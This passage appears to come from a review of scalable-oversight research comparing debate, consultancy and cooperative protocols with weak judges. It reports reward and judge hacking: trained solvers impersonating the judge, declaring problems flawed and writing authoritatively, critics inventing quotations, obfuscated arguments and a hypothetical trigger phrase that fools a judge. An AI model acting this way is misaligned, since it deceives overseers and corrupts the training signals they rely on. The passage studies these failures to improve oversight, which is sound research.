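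The explanation also changed between the two versions. In May, the researchers said the judge's raw capability did not predict where debate would help. In June, Elasky and colleagues said debate helps only if the judge is above a capability threshold, which differs between domains. Below it, judges summarise the arguments instead of checking them, and make basic arithmetic mistakes when they do check. The researchers kept the condition that the critic must be the better classifier.

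The threshold explanation fits the results only if gpt-oss-20B is above the threshold in mathematics and below it in code. This may be true, but with only eight results from five pairs of models, a threshold that can differ between domains could fit almost any pattern. A better test would be to estimate the threshold on some judges and then predict which new judges will benefit.

Elasky and colleagues had also become less confident that the successful judges were checking the critic's opinion, and now thought that much of debate's benefit probably came from judges "rubber stamping" it. The larger Qwen judge's recall (roughly, the share of cases it got right) was 0.875 where the critic was right but only 0.466 where the critic was wrong. Some of this drop is expected, since questions that fool the critic are probably harder. But in May the researchers had already found that the successful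 judges scored within three points of their critics on macro-F1, which is also what we would see if the judges had simply copied them.

If so, the experiment provides little evidence about untrustworthy critics, since nobody told these critics to mislead the judge. In a comment on the update, a researcher who had worked on earlier debate experiments called the protocol a "scaffolded grader" and said scalable oversight needs tests with real opponents. The commenter also worried that macro-F1 might favour debate. Elasky and colleagues replied that all five gains remained significant under Youden's J, but accepted that the format was not adversarial. They plan to train models under both cooperative and competitive rules.

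### Agreeing before the judge decides

If weak judges tend to defer anyway, it may be better for the AIs to settle their disagreement before the judge sees it. Jiang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight*, tested this on hard academic questions to which two models had given different answers, one of them right. In debate, each model defended its original answer for five rounds. In the cooperative protocol, the models looked for the crux, the point on which their disagreement depended. After each exchange, either model could keep its answer or adopt the other's. The judge then read their final positions and chose an answer.

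Judges were right 62.1 percent of the time with the cooperative protocol, 57.0 percent with two consultants who never saw each other's arguments, and 49.2 percent with debate.

Jiang and colleagues then ranked three judges by how well they answered each set of questions alone. GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4 served as the consultants. Cooperation beat debate by an average of 6.3 points with the weakest judges, but lost by 3.7 and 2.8 points with the two stronger tiers. The researchers suggest that a capable judge can benefit from opposing arguments, while a shared conclusion is easier for a weak one to verify.

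However, there is little sign that the judges verified anything. The consultants agreed in at least 96 percent of cases, and the judge accepted 605 of the 607 agreed answers that Jiang and colleagues checked. The cooperative protocol's accuracy therefore depends almost entirely on the consultants. A better judge can improve the results of debate but has almost nothing to do once the consultants agree, which would explain why cooperation loses its advantage. The researchers assume that the consultants are honest. Two dishonest consultants could agree on a false answer, and these judges would almost certainly accept it.

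The ranking of the judges is also uncertain. The questions were so hard that GPT-4o-mini, working alone, got 24.6 percent right on GPQA and Gemma-3-4B got 26.2 percent, when guessing would score 25 percent. GPT-4o-mini did better than Gemma on one of the other two sets and worse on the other. Some of the differences between tiers may therefore be due to chance. The researchers left out their second pair of consultants because the judges hardly differed in ability on those questions.

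A weak judge can also do worse than chance. Jiang and colleagues prove that cooperation beats debate for weak enough judges, assuming among other things that a judge with no ability picks between the two answers at random. But on multiple-choice questions from Humanity's Last Exam, GPT-4o-mini was right after 34.7 percent of the debates between GPT-4o and Claude and 32.6 percent of those between the other two models, both below the 50 percent expected from random guessing. For the GPT-4o and Claude pair, always siding with Claude would have been right 64.4 percent of the time on average, compared with 56.5 percent for cooperation.

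### Rating judges and debaters on one scale

Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, tried to predict how a protocol's success changes with the gap between judge and model. They measured a model's general ability by its Elo rating on Chatbot Arena, where people compare answers from two anonymous models and vote for the better one. They also gave each model two ratings for debate, one as a judge and one as a debater. The judge wins by picking the right answer, and they calculated the probability of this from the judge's rating, *E*<sub>J</sub>, and the debaters' rating, *E*<sub>D</sub>, using the same Elo formula that Khan and colleagues used for contests between debaters. They had 13 models judge debates between copies of each model, found the debate ratings that best matched the results, and plotted them against the general ratings.

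On TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions, models with greater general capability were better judges but had about the same ratings as debaters. The flat debater ratings are understandable, because a more persuasive model argues for the truth on one side of the debate and for the falsehood on the other. Two other datasets gave similar results. On a fourth, both judging ability and debater ratings changed little with general capability.

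From the fitted lines, Engels and colleagues estimate that oversight by debate would succeed 51.7 percent of the time when the judge starts 400 points behind the AI in general ability. In the Arena, a model 400 points behind would win only 1/(1 + 10), or about 9 percent, of the votes. If we treat the 51.7 percent as the result of a single debate, the formula gives the judge's lead in the debate ratings:

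*E*<sub>J</sub> − *E*<sub>D</sub> = 400 × log<sub>10</sub>(0.517 / 0.483) ≈ 12

So a judge rated 400 points below the debaters in general ability is rated 12 points above them in debate. That lead means the judge is right only 1.7 percentage points more often than one who tosses a coin, who would be right half the time and have the same rating as the debaters. The estimated success rates for the three other oversight games were between 9 and 14 percent, but a random player almost never wins those, so debate's higher rate doesn't show that it works better.

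The 400-point estimate is also an extrapolation, because the general ratings of the models in the experiment ranged only from 1103 to 1377, a difference of 274. Each dataset supplied only 20 questions. On the reading tasks, the judge could not see the source text, so those results reflect a gap in information as well as a gap in ability. Engels and colleagues acknowledge that Arena ratings are an imperfect measure of ability and may partly reflect what users like.

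### The gap or the judge?

Replacing a judge with a stronger one narrows the gap between the judge and the AI, but it also raises the judge's own ability, so either change could explain a different result. Keeping the judge and using a stronger AI doesn't solve the problem, because this widens the gap but also changes the quality of the arguments.

*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* reports a test in which the 122B model that had written the arguments replaced the 35B judge on the larger Qwen pairing's code transcripts. Debate's advantage over consultancy fell from 14.0 to 3.3 points.

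With a stronger judge, the score after a debate barely changed, from 0.833 to 0.837, but the score after a consultancy rose from 0.692 to 0.805, because the stronger judge could find more of the errors by itself. Simplifying the original judge's instructions had a similar effect, raising its consultancy score to 0.774 and halving debate's advantage, although the models and the gap between them were the same. So a large gain from debate may partly reflect how badly the judge does in the baseline, and it is not enough to show that debate needs a large gap between judge and model.

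That can't be the whole explanation, because the smallest Qwen judge also had plenty of room to improve and gained nothing. Perhaps debate is most useful to judges that are too weak to find the errors alone but strong enough to recognise them when a critic points them out. If so, making the judge stronger would increase the gain up to a point and then reduce it, and we couldn't tell from the size of the gap whether a stronger judge would gain more or less.

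The two Qwen pairings can't settle this because they differ in both critic and judge. The 4B judge may have been too weak to use good criticism, or its 35B critic may have offered too little of it. Giving the 4B judge the 122B critic's arguments would test this directly.

A judge's unaided accuracy also doesn't predict how it will respond to a debate. Carro and colleagues found that GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4 were both right about 85 percent of the time before reading debates between copies of Claude Opus 4.5. Afterwards, GPT-5.2's accuracy rose to 90 percent and Claude Sonnet 4's fell to 79 percent, though the fall was not quite statistically significant.

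To separate the effect of the gap from the effect of the judge's ability, experimenters have to test each judge with several AIs and each AI with several judges. Engels and colleagues did this, and other researchers have tried it while training the models. In Engels and colleagues' debates, the judge's ability mattered and the debaters' ability mostly didn't, so two judges facing the same gap could have quite different success rates. But the ratings don't show how often the judge would have been right without a debate. A stronger judge may have won more often only because it already knew more of the answers.

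### From two current models to people and superhuman AI

A weak model judging a strong one resembles a human overseeing a superhuman AI because in both cases the judge cannot reliably do the task alone. Gemini 3 Flash solved one in eight of the logic puzzles, but after a debate it classified about 92 percent of the proposed solutions correctly. This is encouraging because it shows that a judge can sometimes oversee work far beyond its own ability.

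However, these puzzles are unusually easy to check. If a critic says that a proposed rule fails on the third example, the judge can check that example. A much more capable AI might produce an engineering design that depends on a theory no human understands, and its critic's objection might depend on the same theory. We can't infer from a gap in solve rates whether the judge could follow that objection. To test this, experimenters would need tasks whose answers they know but where the judge still struggles after someone has pointed out the mistake.

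Small models also fail in ways that people may not. Most programmers who read that a program fails on an input of zero would try zero, but a small model might not. If a four-billion-parameter judge gains nothing from debate because it makes mistakes in arithmetic, this may be only weak evidence about whether debate would help a careful person with a calculator.

Another difference is that the judge and debaters in these pairings came from the same model family. A commenter on the June update pointed out that related models may understand each other's arguments more easily, but that the critic may miss exactly the errors the judge misses. Elasky and colleagues agreed that the failures might be closely related and planned to test models from different families. A human judge would probably have less in common with the critic, so the results could be better or worse.

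Developers might also avoid such a large gap by working in small steps. Engels and colleagues study a scheme in which a trusted model oversees a slightly stronger one, which then becomes the trusted overseer of the next. Each step would involve a modest gap, perhaps like the one between Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6, but every step has to succeed. If each of ten steps works 95 percent of the time and failures are independent, the whole chain works about 60 percent of the time. The failures may not be independent, since a model that is wrongly trusted at one step oversees the model at the next.

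## How results change with the type of task

A protocol that works on one kind of task may fail on another, even with the same judge and debaters, because tasks differ in what a program can check. In a debate about a story, a program can confirm that a quotation is real, but it cannot settle a debate about which of two experiments a laboratory should run.

### What the judge can check

A logic problem contains nothing to quote, but the judge can often check one step without following the rest. If a debater argues that Fae is a cat, that no cat is herbivorous, and that Fae is therefore not herbivorous, the judge needs only those statements to see that the conclusion follows. An opponent can help by pointing to the step that fails. In other fields, the steps are harder to separate. A judge can't assess the claim that an operation is worth the risk without considering nearly everything else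 in the argument, because the answer depends on the patient's age, other illnesses and wishes.

*Limited verification can hurt debate oversight* describes a small experiment in which the judge could verify a few claims, and warns that this can make oversight worse. One possible reason is that a dishonest debater can surround a false claim with true ones, so the judge checks a few, finds nothing wrong, and trusts the liar more.

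If the judge can see the picture a question is about, the task resembles a logic problem, because everyone has the same evidence. In *Debating for Better Reasoning* (2025), the judge could not see the image and relied on the debaters' descriptions. Checking a description against a photograph is much harder than checking a quotation against a story, so an eloquent model that invents details can mislead the judge. The paper suggests letting the judge see part of the image. The 2018 debates about cats and dogs avoided this problem because each revealed pixel was real evidence.

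### Nine datasets compared

In 2024, Kenton and colleagues compared tasks from nine datasets. They turned each dataset into questions with two possible answers and took 128 questions from each.

| Group | Datasets | What the judge lacked |
|---|---|---|
| Extractive | QuALITY stories; BoolQ (yes-or-no questions about Wikipedia articles); GPQA with an expert's explanation | The text, and usually some ability |
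| Closed | MMLU; TruthfulQA; GPQA; PrOntoQA (artificial logic problems); GSM8K (school mathematics, with short programs as answers) | Usually some ability |
| Multimodal | MMMU (college-level questions with images) | Nothing |

Gemini 1.5 Pro did all the arguing in the main experiment. It also served as a judge, as did the weaker Gemini 1.0 Pro, GPT-3.5 and Gemma 7B. All four are now long outdated. Debates and consultancies lasted three rounds, with a limit of 150 words per turn. The six protocols were debate and consultancy, each with assigned and open roles, and direct answering with and without the text.

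With assigned roles, judges were more accurate after debates than after consultancies in all three groups. Consultancy is an easy baseline to beat, because the consultant argues for the wrong answer half the time. Debate compared less favourably with direct answering, where the judge saw neither the text nor any arguments.

How debate changed each judge's accuracy, compared with direct answering without the text:

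| Judge | Extractive | Closed | Multimodal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 7B | No better | Worse | – |
| GPT-3.5 | Better | Better (*p* = 0.037) | – |
| Gemini 1.0 Pro | Better | No significant difference (*p* = 0.1) | – |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | Better | Worse | No significant difference (*p* = 0.11) |

On the extractive tasks, every judge, even the weakest, did best when it could simply read the text.

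Kenton and colleagues think Gemma 7B was too weak to learn much from a debate. Gemini 1.5 Pro wasn't a weak judge on the closed tasks, since the debaters were copies of it. Kenton and colleagues therefore rely mainly on the other two judges and conclude that debate helped a little or not at all when nothing was hidden. Even the small benefit is doubtful, because a *p*-value of 0.037 is weak evidence when only one judge in four improved. The poor result when the judge was a copy of the debaters fits the condition proposed in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, that the critic must be the better classifier.

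We learn little about oversight from the multimodal result. Only Gemini 1.5 Pro could process images, so the judge and debaters were the same model and saw the same image.

Comparing the extractive and closed groups doesn't isolate the effect of hiding text either, because the datasets also differ in subject and difficulty. Hiding a BoolQ article may make little difference to the judge, since language models have already learned much of Wikipedia's content in training. GPQA allows a fairer comparison because the same questions appear with and without hidden text. But the hidden text was an expert's explanation of the correct answer, so the dishonest debater had to use it to support a wrong one. The significance tests also pooled all the datasets in each group, so they didn't compare the two versions of GPQA separately.

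Changing the format made little difference. Judges did as well after one round as after three, which suggests that the rebuttals added almost nothing. Kenton and colleagues call this a mildly negative sign, though debaters trained to win might learn to use the extra rounds. Asking judges to reason step by step before answering had no effect or made them less accurate. The researchers suspect that weak judges relied on their own reasoning and disregarded the better reasoning in the debate. This seems to conflict with the 2026 results, in which the judges that benefited from debate usually did some of their own checking. Perhaps the 2024 judges reasoned too poorly for their checks to help much.

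The debaters' skill also mattered more on extractive tasks, where the judge could not see the text. Judges on these tasks were more accurate when the debaters were more persuasive. On closed tasks, the debaters' ratings and the judge's accuracy both varied much less. Kenton and colleagues suggest that a judge without the text depends more on what the debaters write. If so, the encouraging trend that Khan and colleagues found with QuALITY stories may not extend far beyond reading tasks.

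The researchers also read 24 debates that Gemini 1.5 Pro had judged wrongly, 12 on logic problems from PrOntoQA and 12 on questions from TruthfulQA. In 11 of the logic debates, the judge had made a logical error, often after the honest debater had identified the flaw in the other side's argument. A judge better at logic would probably have got most of these right. Six of the TruthfulQA questions were ambiguous, and the dishonest debater had chosen an interpretation that suited its answer. Better reasoning would not necessarily help there, and experimenters might do better to remove such questions.

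### When the AI chooses the answer

For the open roles, Kenton and colleagues reused existing debates and consultancies instead of running new debates. They asked Gemini 1.5 Pro each question directly, then selected those in which it had argued for the answer it gave. It answered 88 percent of the extractive questions correctly, 84 percent of the closed ones and 71 percent of the multimodal ones.

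In open consultancy, judges were about equally likely to accept the consultant's answer whether it was right or wrong, so they scored well when it was right and badly when it was wrong. In open debate, judges agreed with the AI's choice less often, and they scored slightly worse than in consultancy when the choice was right but much better when it was wrong.

Which protocol has the higher overall accuracy depends on how often the AI is right. If the AI is right in a share *q* of cases, open debate comes out ahead only when

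(accuracy gained on wrong choices) / (accuracy lost on right choices) > *q* / (1 − *q*)

The gain has to be more than 7.3 times the loss for extractive tasks, 5.3 times for closed tasks and 2.4 times for multimodal tasks. This helps explain why judges were more accurate overall with open consultancy on extractive tasks, even though debate exposed more of the AI's mistakes. On closed and multimodal tasks, the strongest judge did about equally well with both protocols, while weaker judges still did better with consultancy.

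If an AI is right 98 percent of the time, debate's gain in accuracy on the questions the AI gets wrong would have to be 49 times its loss on the others to match consultancy overall. Consultancy will therefore tend to score better on overall accuracy as models improve, even if debate remains much better at catching the remaining errors. Kenton and colleagues consider those errors the most important cases for training.

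Part of the loss on right choices may come from forcing the second debater to disagree. Kenton and colleagues suggest letting both debaters choose the same answer. *Quantilized debate and consultancy in image environments* also recommends this, but warns that a second debater who commits to the same answer at the start may contribute only uninformative evidence, so it proposes that the second debater choose an answer only after all the evidence has been presented.

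### What later experiments have added

Kenton and colleagues remained optimistic about debate despite these mixed results. They had only prompted the models to debate, whereas the theory concerns debaters trained to win. Developers had also tuned the judge models mostly to answer questions directly, so judging a debate may have been unfamiliar. The study also used no human judges, and its debaters were far from superhuman.

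Later experiments have addressed some of these limitations, each on a narrower range of tasks. *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* trained debaters on reading questions and used a calibrated judge. In 2026, Kenton and colleagues trained a model and its critic on mathematics. Carro and colleagues used human judges and claims about little-known scientific and technological developments, such as mirror life. Debate helped these judges even though the debaters had no text hidden from them. The 2024 experiment had found little sign of such a gain with language models as judges.

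Training the judges may not help debate more than other protocols. In the 2026 image experiment, debate lost its advantage over consultancy once each protocol had its own trained judge. None of these experiments repeated the comparison across nine datasets, so they can't show whether training the judges or using human ones would change the ranking of the tasks.

### Arguments whose mistakes nobody can find

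In a debate about a story, an honest debater can often expose a false claim by quoting one sentence. AISI describes a harder case, the obfuscated argument, in which a dishonest AI prevents an honest one from efficiently pointing out its mistakes. AISI traces this problem to work by Beth Barnes in 2020.

Suppose a judge has to decide whether a new turbine blade will last twenty years. It won't, but one debater presents a calculation with 1,000 plausible steps to show that it will. The other debater has learned from data on thousands of blades that this one will crack, but can't explain how it knows. It can infer that at least one step is wrong, but not which one, and checking each step takes a day. If there is one mistake and time to check one step, the honest debater has a one in 1,000 chance of finding it. The dishonest debater may not know where the mistake is either, in which case questioning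 it would not help.

The judge can't solve this with a simple rule. If the judge accepts any argument in which nobody has found a mistake, the dishonest debater wins. But if the judge rejects any long argument that the other debater says contains a mistake somewhere, a dishonest debater can defeat a correct calculation by claiming that it contains one.

Michael and colleagues raise the related possibility that a debate ends in a stalemate because both debaters' best arguments are too complex for the judge. In the turbine calculation, a judge could understand every step and still fail to judge the answer correctly.

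A test set with no such questions can't reveal the problem. Judges might be right in 95 percent of debates about stories because the honest side can nearly always find a decisive quotation. We couldn't infer from this how they would do on the turbine question, where the honest debater has no equivalent. Adding a few such questions would not be enough. If they made up 2 percent of a 128-question dataset and the judge got them all wrong, accuracy would fall by at most about two points. That is well within the margin of error, which at an accuracy of 85 percent is about six points in either direction. In an online comment, Irving writes that later oversight experiments have been too underpowered in various ways to detect the problem.

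Untrained debaters might also fail to use obfuscated arguments where they could, because they have not been rewarded for winning. A convincing test would therefore need both questions that allow such arguments and debaters that are strongly rewarded for winning.

UK AISI has asked researchers to build a dataset of questions on which a dishonest AI could use this strategy. Researchers might plant a mistake in a long, correct derivation. They would know where the mistake is, while the honest debater would know only that the conclusion is false. The dataset might not stay useful for long, because the next generation of models may easily find mistakes that current models can't. AISI's *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* lists a solution to obfuscated arguments among the things debate still needs before developers could use it to train an AI towards the right goals.

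One proposed solution is a more structured game between a prover and an estimator. The prover breaks its claim into smaller ones, and the estimator judges how likely each one is to be true, so it doesn't have to find the exact mistake. In *When Debate Fails*, Guan and Hou (2026) studied what AIs learn when they train on such games. The AIs settled into strategies that exploited the estimator's weaknesses or conveyed no useful information. Even if a game rewards honesty in theory, training may not find the honest strategy.

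Most experiments still use free-form debate, in which the debaters argue however they like. Tan, Tsyplenkov and colleagues (2026) examine its limits in *Investigating the limits of free-form debate as a scalable oversight strategy*. Recchia and colleagues see two possible reasons why judges might become less accurate as questions get harder. The judges may find the debates harder to assess, without their mistakes favouring dishonesty. Or arguing for the truth may give a debater less of an advantage, so that both sides make more questionable claims. The second would be worse for training, because debaters would learn to make such claims. Researchers could distinguish the two by checking whether debaters point out real flaws, but this requires solutions whose errors experts have already located.

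### Crisp and fuzzy tasks

Every dataset in the 2024 comparison has an answer key, so the tasks are crisp. Kenton and colleagues argue in a post about their 2026 experiments that nearly all real tasks are at least partly fuzzy. For example, tests can show that a program gives the right output, but not that other programmers will be able to maintain it, or that the AI followed the user's intentions instead of finding a way around the tests.

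They see no practical way for a program to score such qualities. People could assess them, but an AI may produce millions of tokens in a single attempt at a long task, far too many for anyone to read quickly. That leaves models as judges. Convincing a model is often easier than doing the task well, and a fuzzy task has no answer key to show whether the work is good or only convincing. They therefore think oversight protocols are most needed on these tasks.

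Without an answer key, it is also hard to know when to stop training. A developer can measure accuracy on mathematics problems and keep the best version of the model. This is harder to do for open-ended research or summaries of very long documents, so the protocol has to remain reliable throughout training.

Fuzzy tasks, such as giving research advice, are hard to label. Suppose an AI recommends one of two experiments, and that experiment fails. The advice may still have been sensible given what people knew at the time, and nobody finds out what the other experiment would have shown. Experts might disagree about the advice even after seeing the result.

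For experiments on fuzzy tasks, Kenton and colleagues suggest training with smaller models and using a more powerful model's verdicts as a proxy for the ground truth. This is sandwiching with a model in place of the experts. However, the smaller judge and the more powerful one may share biases. If both prefer confident writing, a model that only learns to sound confident will appear to improve. Developers also can't use this check on their most powerful model, because they have no stronger model to judge it.

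AISI wants a benchmark for research advice whose scores do not simply rise with the general progress that comes from more computing power and training on checkable tasks. It also asks for realistic stand-ins for future alignment problems, such as those that might arise when AI systems do AI research. Larger models should do no better than smaller ones on these stand-ins (flat scaling) or do worse (inverse scaling). If larger models did better anyway, a rising score would not show that oversight had improved. The 2024 datasets do not seem to meet this requirement, because the judges' accuracy roughly followed their general ability.

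Flat or inverse scaling can also be a sign of a bad answer key, because better models will disagree with wrong answers more often. The builders of such a dataset would need evidence for their answers that doesn't come from the models they are testing. Past research decisions with known outcomes might provide some, although the models may have read about those outcomes in training.

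## Testing a judge while models are trained to win its approval

In most experiments so far, the judge assessed a fixed set of answers or debates, and researchers counted the correct verdicts. But developers want to use the verdicts as rewards in training, which changes the answers the model writes. In reinforcement learning, the model writes several answers to each question, the judge scores them, and an update makes the high-scoring ones more likely. After many updates, the judge mostly sees the kinds of answers it has rewarded.

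Suppose a judge is right about 95 percent of ordinary answers but accepts anything that ends with "an examiner has confirmed this result". If the model writes that sentence once in 10,000 answers, a test on 1,000 answers has a 90 percent chance of containing no example of it. But the model might write a million answers during training, and whenever a wrong one ends with the sentence, it earns a full reward, so the model writes the sentence more often. If every answer eventually ends that way, the judge will accept them all, and its accuracy will equal the share of answers that are right. Researchers call this judge hacking. Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026), in *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, trained models against seven judges and found that a judge's accuracy on a fixed set of answers did not predict whether a model would learn to exploit that judge.

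To detect judge hacking, experimenters train the model on questions whose answers they know but use only the judge's verdicts as rewards. As training goes on, they measure the model's accuracy against the answer key. If the reward keeps rising while accuracy stalls or falls, the model is learning to win the judge's approval without getting more answers right. A developer without an answer key would see only the rising reward and could mistake it for success.

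### Early training experiments

*Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* taught debaters to argue about stories. The experimenters assigned each debater an answer, which was wrong half the time, and measured how training affected the judge's verdicts. Because the answers were assigned, the experiment can't show whether training on a judge's verdicts improves a model's own answers. More recent experiments therefore let the model write its own.

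In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2025), Wen and colleagues asked people with limited time to check a model's answers to programming tasks and questions about stories, before and after the model was trained. They reported that training made the answers more convincing to people but no more accurate.

A 2026 reanalysis in ICLR Blogposts, *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, found problems in the training code. On the reading task, the model that supplied the rewards never saw the story. The model in training saw only the beginning, which in 86 to 88 percent of cases did not contain enough information to answer the question. It therefore had little chance of learning to answer correctly, and could increase its reward only by making its answers more convincing.

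The reanalysts repeated one of the reading experiments with a newer model, gave both models the full story, and had the trained model reason before answering. Accuracy rose from 49 to 72 percent, and the hacking disappeared. When they cut the stories again but kept the other changes, accuracy stayed near chance but there was still no sign of hacking, so the missing text can't fully explain the earlier hacking. They did not repeat the part with human judges.

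Hiding a story from the judge can be a reasonable way to simulate a weak overseer. But if the model in training can't see the story either, we learn little from the experiment about whether the model would choose to mislead a judge when it could have given the right answer.

### Debate against a frozen judge

In their 2026 experiments, Kenton and colleagues trained a version of Gemini 2.5 Flash on problems like those in the American Invitational Mathematics Examination, a competition for strong school students. The judge was the smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, which they froze, so it could not learn to recognise the model's tricks.

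In the baseline, the model wrote a solution and the judge decided whether the final answer was right. The judge gave eight independent verdicts, and the model's reward was the share of verdicts in its favour. In debate, the same model also played a critic, which read the solution and wrote a short critique before the judge decided. If six of the eight verdicts favoured the solution, the solver received 0.75 and the critic 0.25. Both players could reason privately at length before writing. A comparison run rewarded the model by checking its answers against the correct ones, which gives a rough ceiling on what a judge's rewards could achieve.

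| Source of the reward | Peak accuracy on new problems | After the peak |
|---|---|---|
| Judge reads the solution | 72.63% | Falls |
| Judge reads the solution and a critique | 74.74% | Roughly stable |
| Answer key | 77.30% | Roughly stable |

As calculated earlier, debate recovered 45 percent of the gap between the baseline and the ceiling. Kenton and colleagues put the probability that debate's peak was really higher than the baseline's at 99.87 percent. They acknowledge that this estimate is overconfident because it counts several solutions to the same problem as independent evidence. The estimate also pools three baseline runs with different random seeds and four debate runs with different word limits or prompts.

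They think the difference after the peak matters more than the two-point gain, because a developer without an answer key would probably train the baseline model past its peak.

The transcripts show how the baseline failed. The model learned to insert comments that impersonated the judge or an opponent, to write in an authoritative tone, and to declare problems flawed. Impersonation appeared in about 90 percent of cases by the time training was 30 percent complete, and in nearly all cases by the time it was 60 percent complete. During training, the judge's written assessments also shrank from about 3,000 words to 500 and became more superficial. With a critic present, the model did not develop the same tricks, although it still took shortcuts and sometimes declared a problem flawed.

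Such tricks can spread quickly because they work on any problem, whereas a mathematical technique works on only some. When Kenton and colleagues trained on only a fifth of the problems, the baseline model learned to please the judge sooner. The model trained with the answer key improved faster on the training problems but did worse on new ones. Kenton and colleagues suggest that even a few questions on which the judge is easy to fool could therefore have a large effect.

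Two simpler remedies did worse than the baseline. In one, the judge chose between two solutions, but its preference often depended on something other than correctness, and the model started hacking sooner. In the other, the model had to write its solution in short numbered steps to make checking easier, but accuracy peaked lower and then fell faster.

### When the critic exploits the judge

A critic can also hack the judge. In preliminary runs without a word limit, critiques kept growing longer, the critic won almost every debate, and the solver's accuracy collapsed. Kenton and colleagues fixed this by penalising critiques that exceeded a limit of 50, 100 or 150 words. They think debate training will probably lead to judge hacking unless developers restrict the players in some way.

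The limits did not make the critics honest. One prompt told the critics to confirm correct solutions, and early in training they often did. Later they rarely conceded that a solution was correct, and they behaved the same way whichever prompt they had. They correctly pointed out missing steps, but they also quibbled about the wording of problems and used bold type and capital letters to insist that the solution was wrong.

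In a post about the experiments, Kenton and colleagues say this matters less than it may seem, because after training a developer would keep only the solver's first response and discard the rest of the debate. They compare the critic to a defence attorney, who should make the strongest case whether or not the client is guilty. They worry most that a limit short enough to prevent hacking may also prevent the critic from explaining a subtle mistake.

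Because the researchers knew the correct answers, they could also see accuracy collapsing and adjust the limit until the collapse stopped. Later developers may work on tasks without known answers, where they could see that the critic was winning nearly every debate but couldn't check whether it was right.

To test a weaker judge, Kenton and colleagues turned off the judge's step-by-step reasoning and limited its response to fewer than fifty words. The baseline model hacked this judge faster than the normal one. A critique helped, and letting the solver reply to the critique helped more, although the reply had made no difference with the normal judge. With both the critique and the reply, the model became nearly as accurate as it had with the normal judge and a single critique.

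This is some evidence that extra rounds of debate can make up for a weak judge, but the debates were poor. The critic routinely invented quotations from the solution or falsely claimed that the solver had misread the problem, and the solver replied with accusations and used capital letters.

In the runs described earlier, where the researchers told the solver to give wrong answers, its peak accuracy was still about the same as an ordinary solver's, and debate again did better than the baseline. When they told both players to mislead the weakened judge, the solver's peak accuracy was about the same as in an ordinary debate, but the judge's verdicts were worse.

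Kenton and colleagues also tested whether the critic could do better. They froze the solver and used the answer key to train the critic in two ways. The critic learned to classify solutions reasonably well when rewarded for doing so correctly, but improved only slowly when rewarded for bringing the judge to the correct verdict. So it could learn to recognise many mistakes but had trouble convincing the judge, perhaps because the judge gave noisy verdicts or rarely changed its mind.

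### Better answers from worse verdicts

Kenton and colleagues contrast their results with those of another team's concurrent training experiment, which used easier competition problems. A 30-billion-parameter Qwen model played both solver and critic, and an 8-billion-parameter Llama model was the judge. Debate improved the solver's accuracy more than the baseline did, though less than training with the answer key. The critic learned to attack every solution in harsh, emotive language, and the judge increasingly rejected correct ones. In a four-turn version, the critic first agreed with the solution and then condemned it in the final turn, when the solver could no longer reply.

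The solver could improve while the judge got worse because training depends on how the rewards for different answers to the same question compare. Suppose the judge at first accepts 90 percent of right answers and 60 percent of wrong ones. Later, after the critic has learned to attack every answer, the judge accepts only 20 percent of right answers and 5 percent of wrong ones. If most answers are right, the judge's accuracy has fallen sharply, but a right answer is still more likely to be rewarded than a wrong one, so training still favors right answers. Experimenters should therefore report the trained solver's accuracy as well as the judge's.

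The dispute about this experiment is over how much the solver learned. Kenton and colleagues suspect that the team limited the solver's reasoning to 768 tokens because the problems were too easy for it. If so, part of the gain may have come from the solver learning to do what it already could in fewer tokens, and the results may provide less evidence about whether a weak judge can teach a model something new.

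The limit also saved money. The team estimated that 100 training steps cost about $250, assuming each model output was at most 768 tokens. We can't tell how much the reasoning limit contributed to the two experiments' different results, because they also used different models, judges and problems, and only Kenton and colleagues describe penalising long critiques. The other team published curves from a single random seed and called them "signs of life".

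### Selecting answers as a cheap substitute for training

Because training is expensive and sensitive to its settings, researchers at Arcadia Alignment tried a substitute in 2026. They had a model write many answers to each question and selected those the judge liked best. This is best-of-*n* selection. If the experimenter draws *n* answers at random, with replacement, from a pool of *N* and keeps the one with the highest score, the probability of keeping the answer with rank *r* (where rank *N* is the best) is

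(*r*/*N*)<sup>*n*</sup> − ((*r* − 1)/*N*)<sup>*n*</sup>

With a pool of 50 answers and *n* = 10, the judge's favourite is chosen 18 percent of the time, compared with 2 percent at random. Increasing *n* strengthens the selection without new answers or training.

For debates, the researchers generated 50 solutions per question, 50 critiques of each solution and 20 replies to each critique. They could then make the solver, the critic or both more selective. A selective critic favours the critiques that lower the judge's score most, and a selective solver favours the solutions that hold up best against them. Generating the text cost about $500 per question, because each round multiplies the number of responses.

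The main experiment used Claude Sonnet 4.6 for the debaters and a Qwen model with 35 billion parameters as the judge, on 28 questions that Sonnet usually got wrong. On the programming questions, selecting solutions by the judge's score alone lowered their accuracy while raising the judge's approval. Adding a critic reversed this, and letting the solver reply helped further. On the grid puzzles, selection raised accuracy by about 20 points even without a critic. On proofs in Lean, the solver's reply lowered accuracy, and letting the solver think longer worked better than adding debate.

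Making the critic more selective had no detectable effect on the solver's accuracy. In a follow-up, one of the researchers found that averaging the judge's scores over several ordinary critiques helped a lot, but choosing the most damaging critique added little except in programming debates that included a reply. These results fit poorly with the theory of debate, which relies on each side trying its hardest to win.

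Kenton and colleagues came to the opposite conclusion. In their preliminary training runs, fixed critics were no better than no critic, so they consider it essential to train the critic along with the solver. The results may differ because a solver needs many updates to learn how to beat a fixed critic, and choosing the best of ten or twenty answers is weaker optimization than that. Arcadia Alignment also suggests that stronger selection might reveal a benefit, and its small sample could have missed a modest one.

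One of its examples shows why the content of a critique matters. A program was meant to calculate the average number of steps a random walker takes to visit every point of a tree. For a centre with two branches of length one, its formula gives 6. After a weak critique also gave 6 and concluded that the formula worked in this case, the judge put the chance that the program was right at 59 percent. A stronger critique gave 4, and the judge's estimate fell to zero. Arcadia Alignment presents this as a successful counterexample, but the correct answer is 5. The walker reaches one branch in the first step. Each attempt to reach the other takes two steps and succeeds half the time, which adds four steps on average. The judge was therefore right to reject the program, but was persuaded by a critique that was also incorrect.

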